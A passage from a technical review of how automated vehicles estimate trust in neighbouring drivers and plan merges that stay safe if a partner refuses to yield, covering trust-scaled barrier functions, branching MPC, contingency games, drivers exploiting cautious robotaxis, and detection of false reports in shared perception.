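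Their trust score runs from −1 to 1. It depends on how much room the neighbour's movement leaves before the robot would have no safe action, and on whether the neighbour is moving more safely than it would if it were simply heading for its goal. A high score makes *k* rise over time and a low one makes it fall, so a single bad reading has little effect. The researchers also derive a limit on how fast *k* can fall while still leaving the robot a safe action. The example in which trust suddenly dropped to 0.2 had no such limit.

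The motivating example resembles a merge. A robot wants to go straight on, and an uncooperative robot is about to cross its path. With a small fixed *k*, the first robot backs away and strays far from its route. If *k* can grow as the first robot learns that the other is not chasing it, the first robot can come closer, slow down enough to let the other pass and then carry on. It learns to trust that the other robot will stay on its course, but never expects it to yield. A main-lane driver who holds a steady speed and never lets anyone in could earn trust in the same way.

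In the simulation, three robots crossed an area where two uncooperative robots drove in straight lines and an adversarial robot chased one of the three. All three started with *k* at 0.8. With tuning, they stayed close to their direct routes and reached their goals in time, but with *k* fixed at 0.8 they strayed from those routes and failed to arrive. This is a single scenario, and a larger fixed *k* might also have worked.

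The published settings also contradict the results. The score is positive only if the first ingredient exceeds a minimum, which Parwana and colleagues give as 1.0. But they calculate that ingredient with a function that never quite reaches 1, so no robot could have a positive score, yet their plots show positive scores. They must have used a lower minimum.

The guarantee assumes perfect measurements and unlimited acceleration and braking. It also fails when adversaries surround a robot, because *k* then has to grow without limit until a collision is unavoidable. A car near the end of a ramp, with a closed gap beside it, could be in a similar position.

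### How much trust an action needs

Scaling a limit by trust does not settle how much trust is enough to act on. *A Framework for Dynamic Trustworthiness Assessment in Cooperative and Automated Vehicles* (2025), from the 5G Automotive Association (5GAA), addresses this by comparing an *actual* trust level, based on the evidence available while driving, with a *required* level that engineers set in advance from a risk assessment. The framework assesses whether data from another vehicle is reliable, not whether its driver will yield.

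Both levels consist of the three parts of subjective logic, which are belief, disbelief and uncertainty. In the example, a car receives a radio message that a vehicle ahead is braking hard, and must decide whether to brake automatically. The required level is a belief of at least 0.52, a disbelief of at most 0.175 and an uncertainty of at most 0.4. The minimum belief is a chosen baseline of 0.2 plus 0.16 for each step of risk above the lowest, and the worst relevant risk is two steps above the lowest. The disbelief limit is 1 minus a weighted score for the damage that bad data could do, which is 0.825 here. The uncertainty limit is low because the system cannot detect an attack.

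5GAA works through five scenarios, which differ in how many checks on the sender's data and software fail.

| Scenario | Failed checks | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Meets the required level | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One of three data checks | 0.66 | 0.11 | 0.23 | Yes | Brake at up to 8 m/s² |
| 2 | None | 0.77 | 0 | 0.22 | Yes | Brake at up to 4 m/s² |
| 3 | Two of three data checks | 0.43 | 0.2 | 0.37 | No | Brake at up to 2 m/s² |
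| 4 | All three data checks | 0.33 | 0.3 | 0.37 | No | Only inform the driver |
| 5 | One data check and the software check | 0.2 | 0.265 | 0.535 | No | Ignore the message |

The responses for the first two scenarios look swapped. 5GAA describes the data in Scenario 1 as the most trustworthy and lets the car brake fully without checking its own sensors, although Scenario 2 is better on all three measures.

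The choice of required level also matters more than the example suggests. 5GAA derived the level of 0.52, 0.175 and 0.4 for data from a car's own sensors, but applied it to a position received by radio. It had calculated a looser level of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.6 for radio messages, reasoning that the car relies on them less. Scenario 3 would have met that looser level.

Low trust reduces braking in this example because the car doubts a warning. The danger may not exist, and a needless stop could cause a rear-end collision. Under a CBF, low trust makes the car brake sooner because it doubts the behaviour of the car in front, so the danger is real and more room helps.

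The break-even probability for a merge rises as the lane runs out, so the required trust level should rise too. *Integrity-Gated Eco-CACC* (2026), a study of cooperative driving at traffic signals, ties trust to stopping distance in a way that has this effect. It converts a trust value *T* into a position uncertainty of *σ* ln(1/*T*), where *σ* is a distance the designer sets. The uncertainty is 0 at full trust and grows without limit as trust approaches 0.

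Suppose *σ* is 20 m and a car at 20 m/s needs 60 m to stop, with a half-second delay and braking at 4 m/s². If the stopping distance and the uncertainty together must fit within the remaining road, the car needs a trust value of at least 0.14 with 100 m left, 0.37 with 80 m and 0.78 with 65 m.

### The price of caution

Larger gaps reduce the number of cars a lane can carry. Under the 1.8-second rule, a 5 m car at 30 m/s takes up 63 m of lane, so a lane can carry about 1,710 cars an hour. If drivers leave an extra second behind one car in four, that drops by 11%, to about 1,530. A trust estimate increases capacity only if it lets the car follow most of its neighbours more closely than it otherwise would. A system that starts every stranger at 0 trust may rarely allow this on a busy ramp.

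Keeping extra distance from an untrusted vehicle can also leave less room between the others. Akbari, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *A Factor Graph Model of Trust for a Collaborative Multi-Agent System*, simulated four small robots at an intersection without signals. When 40% of the data that one robot shared was false, the others kept almost twice as far away from it. The researchers then ran four lab cars, one of which shared 40% false information, and reported the smallest distance between each pair in two runs. In the run where the cars compensated for the false information, the distances between the car sharing it and the other three rose from 0.20–0.28 m to 0.31–0.62 m. But two of the three remaining pairs came closer together, one from 0.25 m to 0.18 m and the other from 0.48 m to 0.33 m. With only two runs this could be chance, though it would be expected when several vehicles avoid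 one neighbour in a small space.

On a motorway, a large gap also encourages other drivers to change lanes into it. In the example with the slower car ahead, the follower with a trust value of 0.2 still has a gap of 85 m ten seconds after it starts to brake, while the follower with full trust has closed to 41 m. Ordinary drivers looking for space will use the larger gap, even if nobody is trying to exploit a cautious car.

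Each such lane change can cause the hard braking that the larger gap was supposed to prevent. Suppose a car doing 20 m/s moves into the middle of the 85 m gap, 40 m ahead of the cautious follower, which is now doing 24.5 m/s. The follower's margin becomes −8 m. The formula makes it brake at 2.9 m/s² if its trust value for the newcomer is 0.2, but at 4.7 m/s² with full trust, because a larger *k* also restores a negative margin faster. The follower therefore brakes hardest for the neighbour it trusts most, which is the opposite of the intended effect. A designer needs a separate rule for negative margins, so that a follower can gradually reopen the gap behind a newcomer it has reason to trust.

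## Plans that keep a way out if the neighbour does not yield

The gaps and braking limits in the previous section apply to any plan, but they do not rule out plans that work only if the partner yields, which cause over-commitment. A *contingency plan* has one shared beginning and a separate safe ending for each thing the partner may do. On a ramp, one ending is to merge ahead if the partner yields, and the other is to stop or drop behind if it does not. The vehicle drives the shared beginning while watching the partner, and picks an ending once it can tell which one applies.

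### An opening that suits both endings

In the running example, the ramp vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s with 100 m of lane left, and its partner is 30 m behind at 30 m/s. Suppose the ramp vehicle accepts firm but not harsh braking of up to 3 m/s² if it has to stop, and accelerates at 2 m/s² once it decides to merge ahead. Suppose a yielding partner brakes at 2 m/s² from the start. The table compares three shared openings. The last column shows how close the partner comes if it yields and the ramp vehicle waits until the last moment to decide.

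| Shared opening | Latest moment to decide | Closest the partner comes |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 0.95 s | 17.5 m |
| Hold 20 m/s | 1.67 s | 10.6 m |
| Brake at 1 m/s² | 2.68 s | 0.1 m |

Gentle braking gives the ramp vehicle an extra second to watch its partner, but by then it can no longer merge ahead safely, even if the partner has been yielding all along. Accelerating leaves the most room for the merge but less than a second to judge the partner. Holding speed lets the vehicle either merge or back out, but the 10.6 m gap is a headway of less than half a second at those speeds.

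### Branching model predictive control

Planners find such openings with *model predictive control* (MPC). The software plans a few seconds of driving, carries out the first fraction of a second, then plans again from the new positions. *Optimizing Trajectory-Trees in Belief Space* (2026) traces planning over a tree of possible futures to work by Scokaert and Mayne in 1998. An older method, min-max MPC, chooses a single sequence of actions for the worst case.

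Branching MPC plans a separate sequence of actions for each possible future, but all the sequences begin with the same actions. *Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC* (Bouzidi, Derajic and colleagues, 2025) describes a version for driving that looks 4 seconds ahead in steps of 0.1 seconds.

1. A neural network predicts six possible paths for each nearby road user and gives each path a probability.
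2. For each prediction, the software works out which positions the vehicle could reach at each moment without hitting anyone. These positions form a *driving corridor*.
3. If two corridors largely overlap, the software merges them, keeps only the positions that belong to both, and adds their probabilities. Each corridor that remains becomes a *branch*.
4. An optimiser finds a sequence of steering and acceleration commands for each branch. Each sequence must stay inside its own corridor, and all of them must be identical until the *branching time*.
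5. The vehicle carries out the first step, and the process starts again.

The optimiser looks for the lowest total cost, which covers slow progress, straying from the route and abrupt control. It multiplies the cost of each branch by the branch's probability, its *branch weight*. A trust value can serve as this weight. With a trust value *T* and two branches, the total is

*T* × (cost if the partner yields) + (1 − *T*) × (cost if it refuses).

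*T* must then be the probability that the partner will yield. TGLD's measure of decisiveness would not be suitable, and a value from discounted counts, which may never exceed 0.71, would first have to be converted to this probability.

### Branching too early or too late

In *Contingency Games for Multi-Agent Interaction*, Peters, Bajcsy and colleagues (2023) show the problems with branching a plan immediately or never, using a car approaching a pedestrian who may walk to either side of the road. If the plan branches at the first step, the car has to pick a side immediately. With the two sides equally likely, it has a 50% chance of being on a collision course. If the plan never branches, one path has to be safe in both cases, so the car treats both sides of the road as blocked and brakes hard.

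The researchers varied the branching time within a 5-second plan for 70 pedestrian starting positions. Plans that branched after about a second had a lower cost function value on average than plans that never branched.

To choose the branching time, the planner simulates the observations it would receive under each possible intention and updates its belief. For each intention, it finds when the remaining uncertainty would fall below a set level, then branches at the latest of these times. With two intentions, the level that Peters and colleagues chose corresponds to being about 96% sure. In the running example, a belief that starts at 0.5 takes about 2.4 seconds to reach 96% if every second brings evidence as strong as in the earlier one-step update, but the ramp vehicle can hold 20 m/s for only 1.67 seconds before it must decide.

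*Interaction and Decision Making-aware Motion Planning using Branch Model Predictive Control* (Oliveira, Nair and Wahlberg, 2023) describes a planner that keeps all branches of its plan identical for a set time after the other driver has chosen, because prediction software needs time to detect the choice.

### Postponing the decision

Bouzidi and colleagues calculate how long a vehicle can delay its decision. For two branches, the method works backwards from the end of the plan, assuming maximum acceleration in the branch that takes the vehicle furthest and maximum braking in the branch that keeps it furthest back. The latest possible branching time is the last step at which a single position and speed can still lead into both corridors. The planner then checks whether any lane change also fits.

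In a simulated intersection with 12 other road users, the planner needed 1.7 seconds to be sure enough of what the others would do, but its two corridors allowed only 0.9 seconds. It therefore replaced the more ambitious corridor with a cautious one that covered the same prediction and left more time. The car then completed its turn, while a version that did not check whether it had enough time failed to cross safely. On a ramp, the equivalent would be to give up merging ahead of the partner and aim to merge behind it.

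If the planner has no cautious corridor to fall back on, it branches at the latest feasible time, even though the neighbour's intention is still unclear. The vehicle then has to commit to one branch, which may be the wrong one.

### Robust, optimistic and weighted planners

Oliveira and colleagues compared three planners on a simulated road with a traffic light whose colour the car cannot see until it is close. The robust planner assumes that the light is red. The optimistic planner drives as though the light were green but makes sure that it could still stop. The weighted planner gives red and green a probability of 0.5 each. (The paper calls the optimistic planner "Contingency MPC", although the weighted planner also prepares for both colours.)

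All three can be seen as one planner with different branch weights. Suppose a car travelling at 15 m/s is 60 m from a traffic light and can see its colour from 30 m. The planner adds up a penalty for each 30 m stretch, equal to the square of the car's deceleration, and multiplies the second penalty by the weight it gives to red.

| Planner | Weight on red | Braking before the colour is visible | Braking afterwards if red |
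|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic with a fallback | 0 | 0 | 3.75 m/s² |
| Weighted | 0.5 | 1.25 m/s² | 2.5 m/s² |
| Robust | 1 | 1.9 m/s² | 1.9 m/s² |

The optimistic planner can always stop the car, but it doesn't account for how uncomfortable the stop will be. In the simulations, it performed about as well as the weighted planner when a red light was unlikely, but worse as red became more likely, because it braked abruptly for each red light. The robust planner never did better than the weighted one on average. In a merge with a driver who might speed up, hold speed or slow down, the robust planner always went behind, while the weighted planner kept the option of going ahead if the driver slowed.

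Bouzidi and colleagues report results from 100 random simulated merges with three other vehicles. The single-prediction planner accounts only for the most likely behaviour and has no fallback.

| Planner | Merged | Gave up | Collided | Mean speed | Mean jerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prediction | 87% | 7% | 6% | 6.84 m/s | 1.63 m/s³ |
| Robust, one path for four predictions | 87% | 13% | 0% | 6.40 m/s | 1.28 m/s³ |
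| Branching, without the postponement check | 94% | 6% | 0% | 8.18 m/s | 1.08 m/s³ |
| Branching, with the check | 96% | 4% | 0% | 8.17 m/s | 1.06 m/s³ |

Of these four planners, only the single-prediction one collided. The robust planner gave up most often, and the two branching planners gave up least often. Most of the gain comes from branching. The postponement check added two merges in 100, which could be chance, so the main evidence for the check is the single intersection scene. The simulated drivers followed IDM, and the average speeds were much lower than on the ramp in the running example.

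### When the weight is wrong

A branch's weight affects how the vehicle drives the shared opening, but the corridors and other safety limits apply to every branch, whatever its weight. Suppose the ramp vehicle would accelerate at 2 m/s² if it knew that the partner would yield, and brake at 2 m/s² if it knew that the partner would not. If the planner weights these branches by *T* and 1 − *T*, where *T* is the trust value, and the penalty in each is the squared difference from the ideal acceleration, the best shared acceleration is 4*T* − 2. That is 0 at a trust value of 0.5 and 1.6 m/s² at 0.9.

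Suppose the shared opening lasts 1.5 seconds and the ramp vehicle must still be able to stop at 3 m/s². This limits its acceleration during the opening to 0.3 m/s². Any trust value above about 0.57 produces the same movement, so an estimate of 0.9 that should have been 0.6 does no harm. If the shared opening lasts only 1 second, the limit rises to 1.8 m/s², and the same mistake makes the vehicle drive faster towards the end of its lane.

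A value that is too low is less dangerous than one that is too high. At 0.1, the ramp vehicle brakes at 1.6 m/s² and loses its chance to merge ahead, so it wastes time and may end up stuck.

In *RACP*, Mustafa and colleagues use a risk cap instead of a hard limit. They define risk as the probability of a collision multiplied by its severity, which depends on the vehicles' masses and speeds. The planner rejects any shared opening whose risk across all predicted behaviours exceeds the cap, and checks each ending only against the behaviour it is meant for. It weights the branches by a belief that it updates from new observations, because the researchers consider the probabilities from prediction software unreliable.

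The risk calculation still uses those probabilities. If the software gives a refusal a probability of 1%, the refusal adds very little to the calculated risk, even if it would certainly cause a crash. A poor prediction can therefore weaken the cap, whereas a hard limit on every branch would still hold.

A planner also loses this protection when it drops the branch for one of the other driver's possible choices. In *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, a review of the field, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) suggest 0.95 as an example of a probability at which a planner could treat that choice as settled. Below that, they argue, the plan has to cover both outcomes. Even when a perfectly calibrated estimate is 0.95, the other driver makes the less likely choice about once in 20 times.

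A planner can also influence the weights it gives to the other driver's possible actions. Oliveira and colleagues tested this at an intersection without priority rules. They used a formula that other researchers had fitted to 30 experienced drivers in a simulator, which predicts whether a driver will cross or stop, partly from the automated vehicle's motion. With fixed weights of 0.5, the automated vehicle slowed down. With the formula, it sped up to signal that it would cross, which raised the predicted probability of the other driver stopping to 0.856. The planner then accepted a more abrupt manoeuvre if the other driver crossed, which had a predicted probability of 0.144. If real drivers respond less to the signal than the formula predicts, the vehicle will need that manoeuvre more often than predicted.

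### Contingency games

In the simplest branching planners, the partner's possible paths do not depend on what the vehicle does. *Situation-Aware Interactive MPC Switching for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes such a "non-reactive" planner, in which the partner keeps doing roughly what it is doing now, and a "reactive" one that includes a model of how the partner responds to the vehicle.

Whether a planner accounts for other cars' reactions matters most when its own vehicle has already stopped. Oliveira and colleagues simulated a stopped vehicle that had to pull out in front of a fast car. The vehicle waited when its planner assumed the car would hold its speed, and in steady traffic it could have waited indefinitely. It went first when the planner predicted that the car would slow down. The planner limited how much braking it could predict from the other car, so that the vehicle would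 not force its way in.

In a *contingency game*, the vehicle and its partner each plan in response to the other. Peters and colleagues model the partner as several possible versions, one for each intention it might have. Each version chooses its best path in response to the ending the vehicle has prepared for it. The vehicle chooses its shared opening and all its endings in response to every version, weighted by how likely it believes each one is. The solution is an equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing only its own plan.

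Peters and colleagues tested this with the pedestrian and with a highway overtaking manoeuvre, in which the car ahead might or might not change lanes. Planners that considered only one future failed significantly more often than the others, all of which failed in fewer than 1% of runs. Of these safer planners, the contingency game scored better on the planning objective than one that did not account for learning more later, but only when it estimated the branching time as it went along. A version given the right branching time in advance did better still, so estimating this time more accurately would help. The simulated people acted according to the same game that the planner was solving, which makes them easier to predict than real drivers.

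The intentions of the cars on either side of a gap may become clear at different times. If the plan has a single branching time, the vehicle must either commit before it understands the second car or ignore what it already knows about the first. *Cascaded consensus splitting for multi-branch contingency games* (Lechardoy, de las Heras Molins and colleagues, 2026) gives the plan several branching times. The paper tested this with a robot that had to pass two people in turn, the second of whom started moving later. In 100 simulated runs, the robot succeeded in 94%, compared with 66% for a planner with a single branching time.

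In the 62 runs that both planners completed, the new one also varied its controls 26% less. However, these counts imply that the older planner succeeded in four of the six runs in which the new one failed. Some failures occurred because the solver had not finished reconciling the branches and returned a plan that broke the safety limits. Limits on every branch therefore protect the vehicle only if the solver finds a plan that respects them.

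### Two merging planners from 2026

*Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* describes a planner that allows for several possible futures without fixing in advance when its plan must branch. The planner tries many variations of the vehicle's motion over the next few seconds and groups similar ones. For each group, a neural network generates several possible responses from the surrounding traffic, step by step. The probabilities of these responses change along the plan, so the planner estimates less risk for a movement that would soon make the partner's intention clear.

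The planner whose probabilities shift along the plan had no collisions in 20 on-ramp runs. A planner that predicted the other cars without considering its own movements collided in 10% of runs, and one that assumed they would respond to the plan it had chosen in the previous step collided in 25%. A third comparison planner used the same method as the first but kept the probabilities fixed along the plan, and it collided in 15% of runs. The difference between those two is only three collisions, which is weak evidence that shifting the probabilities prevents collisions.

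In merges between adjacent lanes, the new planner succeeded 75% of the time and the others 37.5 to 62.5%. The figures of 37.5% and 62.5% are impossible with the stated 20 runs, but all the percentages would fit 16 runs, which would make the new planner's lead over the next best two merges. In left turns across oncoming traffic, it had no collisions and got stuck in 5% of runs, while the others collided in 5 to 10% and got stuck in 10 to 30%. The new planner did better in all three manoeuvres, which is stronger evidence than any single comparison.

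Qi and colleagues postpone the decision differently. Their vehicle keeps a number, called its opinion, whose sign determines whether it merges ahead or behind. It estimates the partner's speed from recent positions. An estimate in the upper half of the partner's possible range moves the opinion towards merging behind, and one in the lower half moves it towards merging ahead. The vehicle then picks a speed that is safe for every speed the partner might reasonably choose within that half.

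The vehicle merged safely in all 100 trials against partners that held a random fixed speed, and in all 100 against partners that ran the same strategy with a random preference for going first or second. The researchers then had a partner alternate between high and low speeds during the merge. The vehicle changed its speed and its place in the order each time, and the pair stayed within the safe combinations throughout.

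That test shows one encounter, and the simulated vehicles can change speed instantly. A real vehicle that switched from merging ahead at 24 m/s to merging behind at 16 m/s would need 4 seconds and 80 m to slow down at a comfortable 2 m/s². The strategy also assumes that the partner accepts one of the two orders, so the test does not include a driver who blocks both.

### Computing time and the number of branches

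Four neighbours with two possible intentions each have 16 possible combinations of intentions, and with three each they have 81. Peters and colleagues report that the time to solve their games generally grows with the cube of the problem's size, so eight times as many branches could take about 500 times as long.

Lechardoy and colleagues reduce this growth by solving the branches in parallel. With two uncertain people, their planner took 0.46 seconds per step on average, more than twice the simulation's 0.2-second time step. With four uncertain vehicles, it typically took 2.14 seconds, during which a ramp vehicle at 20 m/s travels about 43 m.

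Merging similar corridors makes planning faster. Bouzidi and colleagues' planner took 64 milliseconds with two branches, while a branching planner that kept four predictions separate took 233. Adding a third branch did not raise the success rate. Merging is also safer in principle than deleting unlikely predictions, because the merged corridor has to satisfy every prediction it replaces. But if too many corridors remain after merging, the planner keeps only the most probable ones. The plan could then leave out an unlikely refusal to yield that needs its own corridor.

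### A partner who changes course after the choice

Contingency planners generally assume that the partner's intention is clear by the branching time and does not change afterwards. *Context-Triggered Contingency Games for Strategic Multi-Agent Interaction* (2025) states this as a formal condition that one intention has a probability of 1 from then on. Zheng and colleagues describe the mismatch between the changes a planner expects and the actual changes as a fundamental challenge.

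In the running example, suppose the ramp vehicle holds 20 m/s for 1.67 seconds, sees its partner braking and decides to merge ahead. It accelerates at 2 m/s², and a second later the partner speeds up again. The ramp vehicle is now travelling at 22 m/s with 46 m of lane left, and stopping within it would require braking at 5.3 m/s². It has over-committed, although its plan was sound until then.

Frequent replanning helps only while the vehicle still has an alternative. The planner could wait for stronger evidence, but the vehicle would have to slow down and might lose the gap. Zheng and colleagues recommend combining branching plans with a separate layer that reacts once a danger is evident, such as a control barrier function. That layer can brake as soon as the partner changes course, but the vehicle cannot recover the lane it has already used.

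## Partners who exploit or mislead the trust estimate

A contingency plan protects a vehicle when a partner refuses to yield, but it does not make refusals less common. Drivers who learn that automated vehicles always give way may refuse more often, and a partner that knows what raises its trust value can behave well until refusing benefits it. In both cases the partner is responding to the vehicle's policy, so its past behaviour predicts its next move less reliably.

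### Drivers who count on a yield

*Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) covers the largest set of real encounters. It uses recordings published by the robotaxi company Waymo to compare 706 cases in which a driver moved into the lane just ahead of a Waymo car with 3,172 cases involving nearby human-driven vehicles. The median gap was 7.58 m for Waymo cars and 9.57 m for human-driven vehicles. When the vehicle behind was travelling at 40 to 65 km/h, the medians were 7.51 m and 9.25 m, so a difference in traffic speed does not explain the result.

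Deliberate exploitation is only one possible reason for cutting in ahead of a Waymo car. Drivers who did so were typically 6.9 km/h faster than the Waymo car, compared with 3.8 km/h for cut-ins ahead of a human-driven vehicle (HV). Alhuraish and colleagues take this as a sign that drivers expected the Waymo car to accommodate them, but a driver who is pulling away also needs less room. In 91% of these cut-ins, the Waymo car was not closing on the car that cut in. Gaps under 5 m were rarer ahead of Waymo cars (9.1%) than ahead of HVs (14.4%), which does not suggest reckless bullying. The researchers add that Waymo cars leave larger gaps, which alone may encourage cut-ins.

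An experiment for NHTSA, reported in *Conventional Vehicle Driver and Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Interactions* (Jenness, Benedick and colleagues, 2026), found no such difference. The researchers drove a research vehicle along a fixed freeway route, sometimes as an ordinary car and sometimes made to look self-driving. Nearby drivers looked at the mock-up for longer and took longer to pass it, but cut-ins and tailgating did not differ significantly. The experiment varied the vehicle's appearance, so this result and the earlier one could both hold if drivers react more to how a vehicle drives than to how it looks.

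Drivers also differ in how readily they exploit automated vehicles' caution. In *Behavioral adaptation in mixed traffic* (2026), 36 people drove in a simulator where automated vehicles made up 0, 25, 50 or 75% of the traffic. As that share rose, aggressive and moderate drivers exploited this caution more when changing lanes, and aggressive drivers also did so when turning left. Defensive drivers did not change their behavior in either maneuver. A vehicle that learned its starting trust value when automated vehicles were rare could therefore overestimate how trustworthy some drivers are once automated vehicles are more common.

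People may exploit a machine even when they believe it will cooperate. LMU Munich's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI* describes experiments in which people expected artificial agents to be as cooperative as humans but reciprocated less often. Autonomous safety systems may also weaken drivers' norms of reciprocity with each other. *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (Shirado et al., 2023) reports this effect among online drivers who steered remote-controlled robotic cars in a game of chicken.

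Song (2026), in *The Impact of Cut-ins on Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Flow*, calculated how widespread exploitation could affect a busy road. The model's human drivers know that a CAV will brake for them and assume that another human will not, so they cut in ahead of a CAV if the gap is at least 12 m but need at least 23 m ahead of a human-driven vehicle. On a simulated stretch where vehicles change lanes, capacity fell from about 1,400 to 1,300 vehicles an hour when half the vehicles were CAVs. The loss was greatest at around 45% CAVs, because exploitation requires both a CAV and a human driver to cut in front of it. Capacity exceeded that of all-human traffic only above 85% CAVs.

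The loss depends heavily on the assumptions. Every human driver in the model is willing to exploit a CAV, and each aggressive cut-in disturbs traffic for 20 seconds. If the disturbance lasts 5 seconds instead, the loss falls from 7% to about 1%. The road simulation also uses gap thresholds of 10 m and 30 m in place of 12 m and 23 m. If gaps average 45 m and vary at random, 29% of them are between 10 m and 30 m, compared with 17% between 12 m and 23 m.

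### Making refusal costly

A standard response to exploitation in game theory is to punish it in the next round. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, tested this in an online game. A human-controlled car and a virtual self-driving car approached a one-lane bridge from opposite ends, and the closer car had the right of way. Players earned 13 cents a round, minus a cent for every two seconds they took to cross.

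For 18 players, the self-driving car was always cautious and backed off the bridge if the human drove onto it out of turn. For another 37, the car began cautiously but, if the human bullied it, punished them in the next round. It drove onto the bridge and blocked the way for 18 seconds, so that the human could earn no more than 2 cents, and sounded its horn throughout. The researchers call this a *Stackelberg punishment*, the policy that is best for the self-driving car among those that hold the other player's reward below a cap.

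About 15% of the players never bullied the car. All 16 players in the cautious group who bullied it once did so again, compared with 17 of 31 in the punishment group (*p* = 0.0016). The horn may have contributed to this difference, since only the punishing car used it. One player in the cautious group described using the car's tendency to reverse "to my advantage".

The deterrent depends on the driver later meeting a car with a record of the offence. In the game, crossing out of turn earns a player about 12 cents instead of 10, and the punishment costs at least 8, so bullying is worthwhile unless the chance of such a meeting is more than about one in four. A driver on a ramp rarely meets the same robotaxi twice. A fleet could raise the chance of meeting a car with a record by sharing its records, but a mistaken record would then affect how every car in the fleet treats an innocent driver.

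Punishment on a real road is also dangerous. Blocking a lane for 18 seconds when 1,800 cars an hour are arriving would hold up nine uninvolved drivers, and those at the back of the queue might have to brake harshly. The cars in the game moved one position at a time, and Cooper and colleagues leave open how their policy would work alongside a real car's safety features. Song suggests instead that CAVs close the exploitable gap by following at less than 12 m in areas where many vehicles change lanes. At the model's free-flow speed of 30 m/s, a 12 m gap is a headway of 0.4 seconds, which leaves almost no time to react if the car ahead brakes.

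A safer deterrent is to remove the gain without adding a penalty. A vehicle with the right of way can keep going while it could still stop comfortably, and yield only if the other driver does push in. The trick would then stop working for some of those drivers. Waymo may have moved in this direction. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) reported that its cars, long known as extremely cautious, had begun to drive more assertively in San Francisco. Waymo's recordings first appeared in 2021, so the smaller gaps that Alhuraish and colleagues measured may not reflect how drivers treat its cars now.

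Drivers who don't want to exploit a vehicle also seem to prefer one that responds to them. Yang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles*, had 50 New York drivers meet automated cars at virtual intersections without traffic lights. One car always yielded, one never did, and one decided with a neural network trained on encounters between human drivers. Drivers found the responsive car the most relaxing and the never-yielding car the most stressful. They hesitated most with the always-yielding car, but it crept forward at a constant low speed, which participants found ambiguous. A car that yielded by stopping clearly might have done better. One participant recalled stopping opposite a Waymo in San Francisco, where neither car moved for up to 30 seconds.

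### Good behaviour as a strategy

A partner can also cooperate to earn trust, then defect when the stakes are highest. A vehicle whose trust estimate reacts faster detects such a partner sooner, but it also distrusts a larger number of honest partners.

Suppose the ramp vehicle judges its partner twice a second and becomes guarded after a set number of refusals in a row. It wrongly records a refusal in one judgement out of ten, and an encounter lasts ten judgements. The last two columns show how hard the ramp vehicle must brake from 20 m/s when it notices a deceptive partner, depending on how much lane was left when the refusals began.

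| Refusals before distrust | Honest partners wrongly distrusted | Braking if refusals begin at 80 m | Braking if they begin at 60 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 2.9 m/s² | 4.0 m/s² |
| 2 | 8% | 3.3 m/s² | 5.0 m/s² |
| 3 | 0.7% | 4.0 m/s² | 6.7 m/s² |

If one partner in twenty is deceptive, 93% of the partners that the one-refusal rule flags are honest, compared with 12% for the three-refusal rule. But no rule in the table avoids harsh braking when the partner waits until 60 m to refuse, and a deceptive partner can choose when to refuse. The ramp vehicle should therefore keep a plan that still works if the partner refuses, however good the partner's record is.

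Ordinary drivers have little reason to plan such a deception. The risk is greater when vehicles share sensor data, because an attacker who controls one vehicle can choose which report to falsify.

### One false report among many true ones

In *collaborative perception*, connected vehicles share what their sensors detect, so one vehicle can learn about a car hidden behind a lorry. *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2025) presents an estimator for this setting that jointly estimates how far to trust each vehicle and how likely each tracked object is to be real. MATE starts from prior estimates and carries the latest values forward in time. It then updates both estimates by comparing what each vehicle reported with what that vehicle should have seen.

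In tests by Liu and colleagues, the pooled estimator MATE caught only 11% of the attackers who invented an object. MATE can miss an occasional lie from a partner with a long record. An invented object also has no history, so the attacker's own reports help make it look real, and uncertainty about whether it exists reduces the attacker's penalty.

SABER, the estimator that Liu and colleagues built in response, keeps MATE as its first layer and adds a second layer that examines suspicious reports one object at a time. The second layer is selective about what counts as evidence:

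- If a vehicle does not report an object, SABER counts this against it only if the vehicle has declared that it can see the place in question.
- SABER adds new evidence only for objects within a set distance of at least one vehicle in the group. In the researchers' measurements, most honest detection errors involved objects more than 50 m away.
- SABER judges whether an object exists from the other vehicles' reports alone. It excludes the suspect's reports, including past ones, so a liar cannot support its own story.
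- Evidence counts for more when the other vehicles settle the matter more clearly. If *q* is the estimated probability that the object exists, the weight is proportional to |2*q* − 1|. It is 0.8 of the maximum when *q* is 0.9 or 0.1, 0.2 when *q* is 0.6, and zero when *q* is 0.5.

SABER's ability to detect attackers depends heavily on excluding the suspect's reports. When Liu and colleagues included them and kept the same trust threshold, SABER caught 6% of the attackers who hid an object, down from 90%, and none of those who invented one, down from 100%. Requiring less evidence to flag an attacker did not fix this version, which still raised more false alarms than the full system.

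The tests used 688 cases from OPV2V, a simulated dataset in which three to five vehicles share their perception. In each case, all vehicles behaved honestly for ten frames, and then one hid or invented one to three objects for the next ten. The results earlier in this report were for vehicles that send lists of objects. Liu and colleagues also tested vehicles that share the intermediate output of their neural networks, which an attacker has to alter indirectly. The table covers attacks on a single object. The basic attack uses a general-purpose optimisation method, and the stronger one uses a method designed for shared perception.

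| Attack | MATE caught | MATE wrongly flagged | SABER caught | SABER wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide an object, basic | 77% | 26% | 49% | 1.3% |
| Hide an object, stronger | 95% | 26% | 86% | 1.3% |
| Invent an object, basic | 27% | 21% | 56% | 1.4% |
| Invent an object, stronger | 34% | 21% | 88% | 1.4% |

MATE caught more of the vehicles that hid an object, but it also flagged about a quarter of the honest ones, and a similar share before any attack had started. Some of the attackers that SABER missed had failed to hide their target, since the basic attack worked in only 64% of cases.

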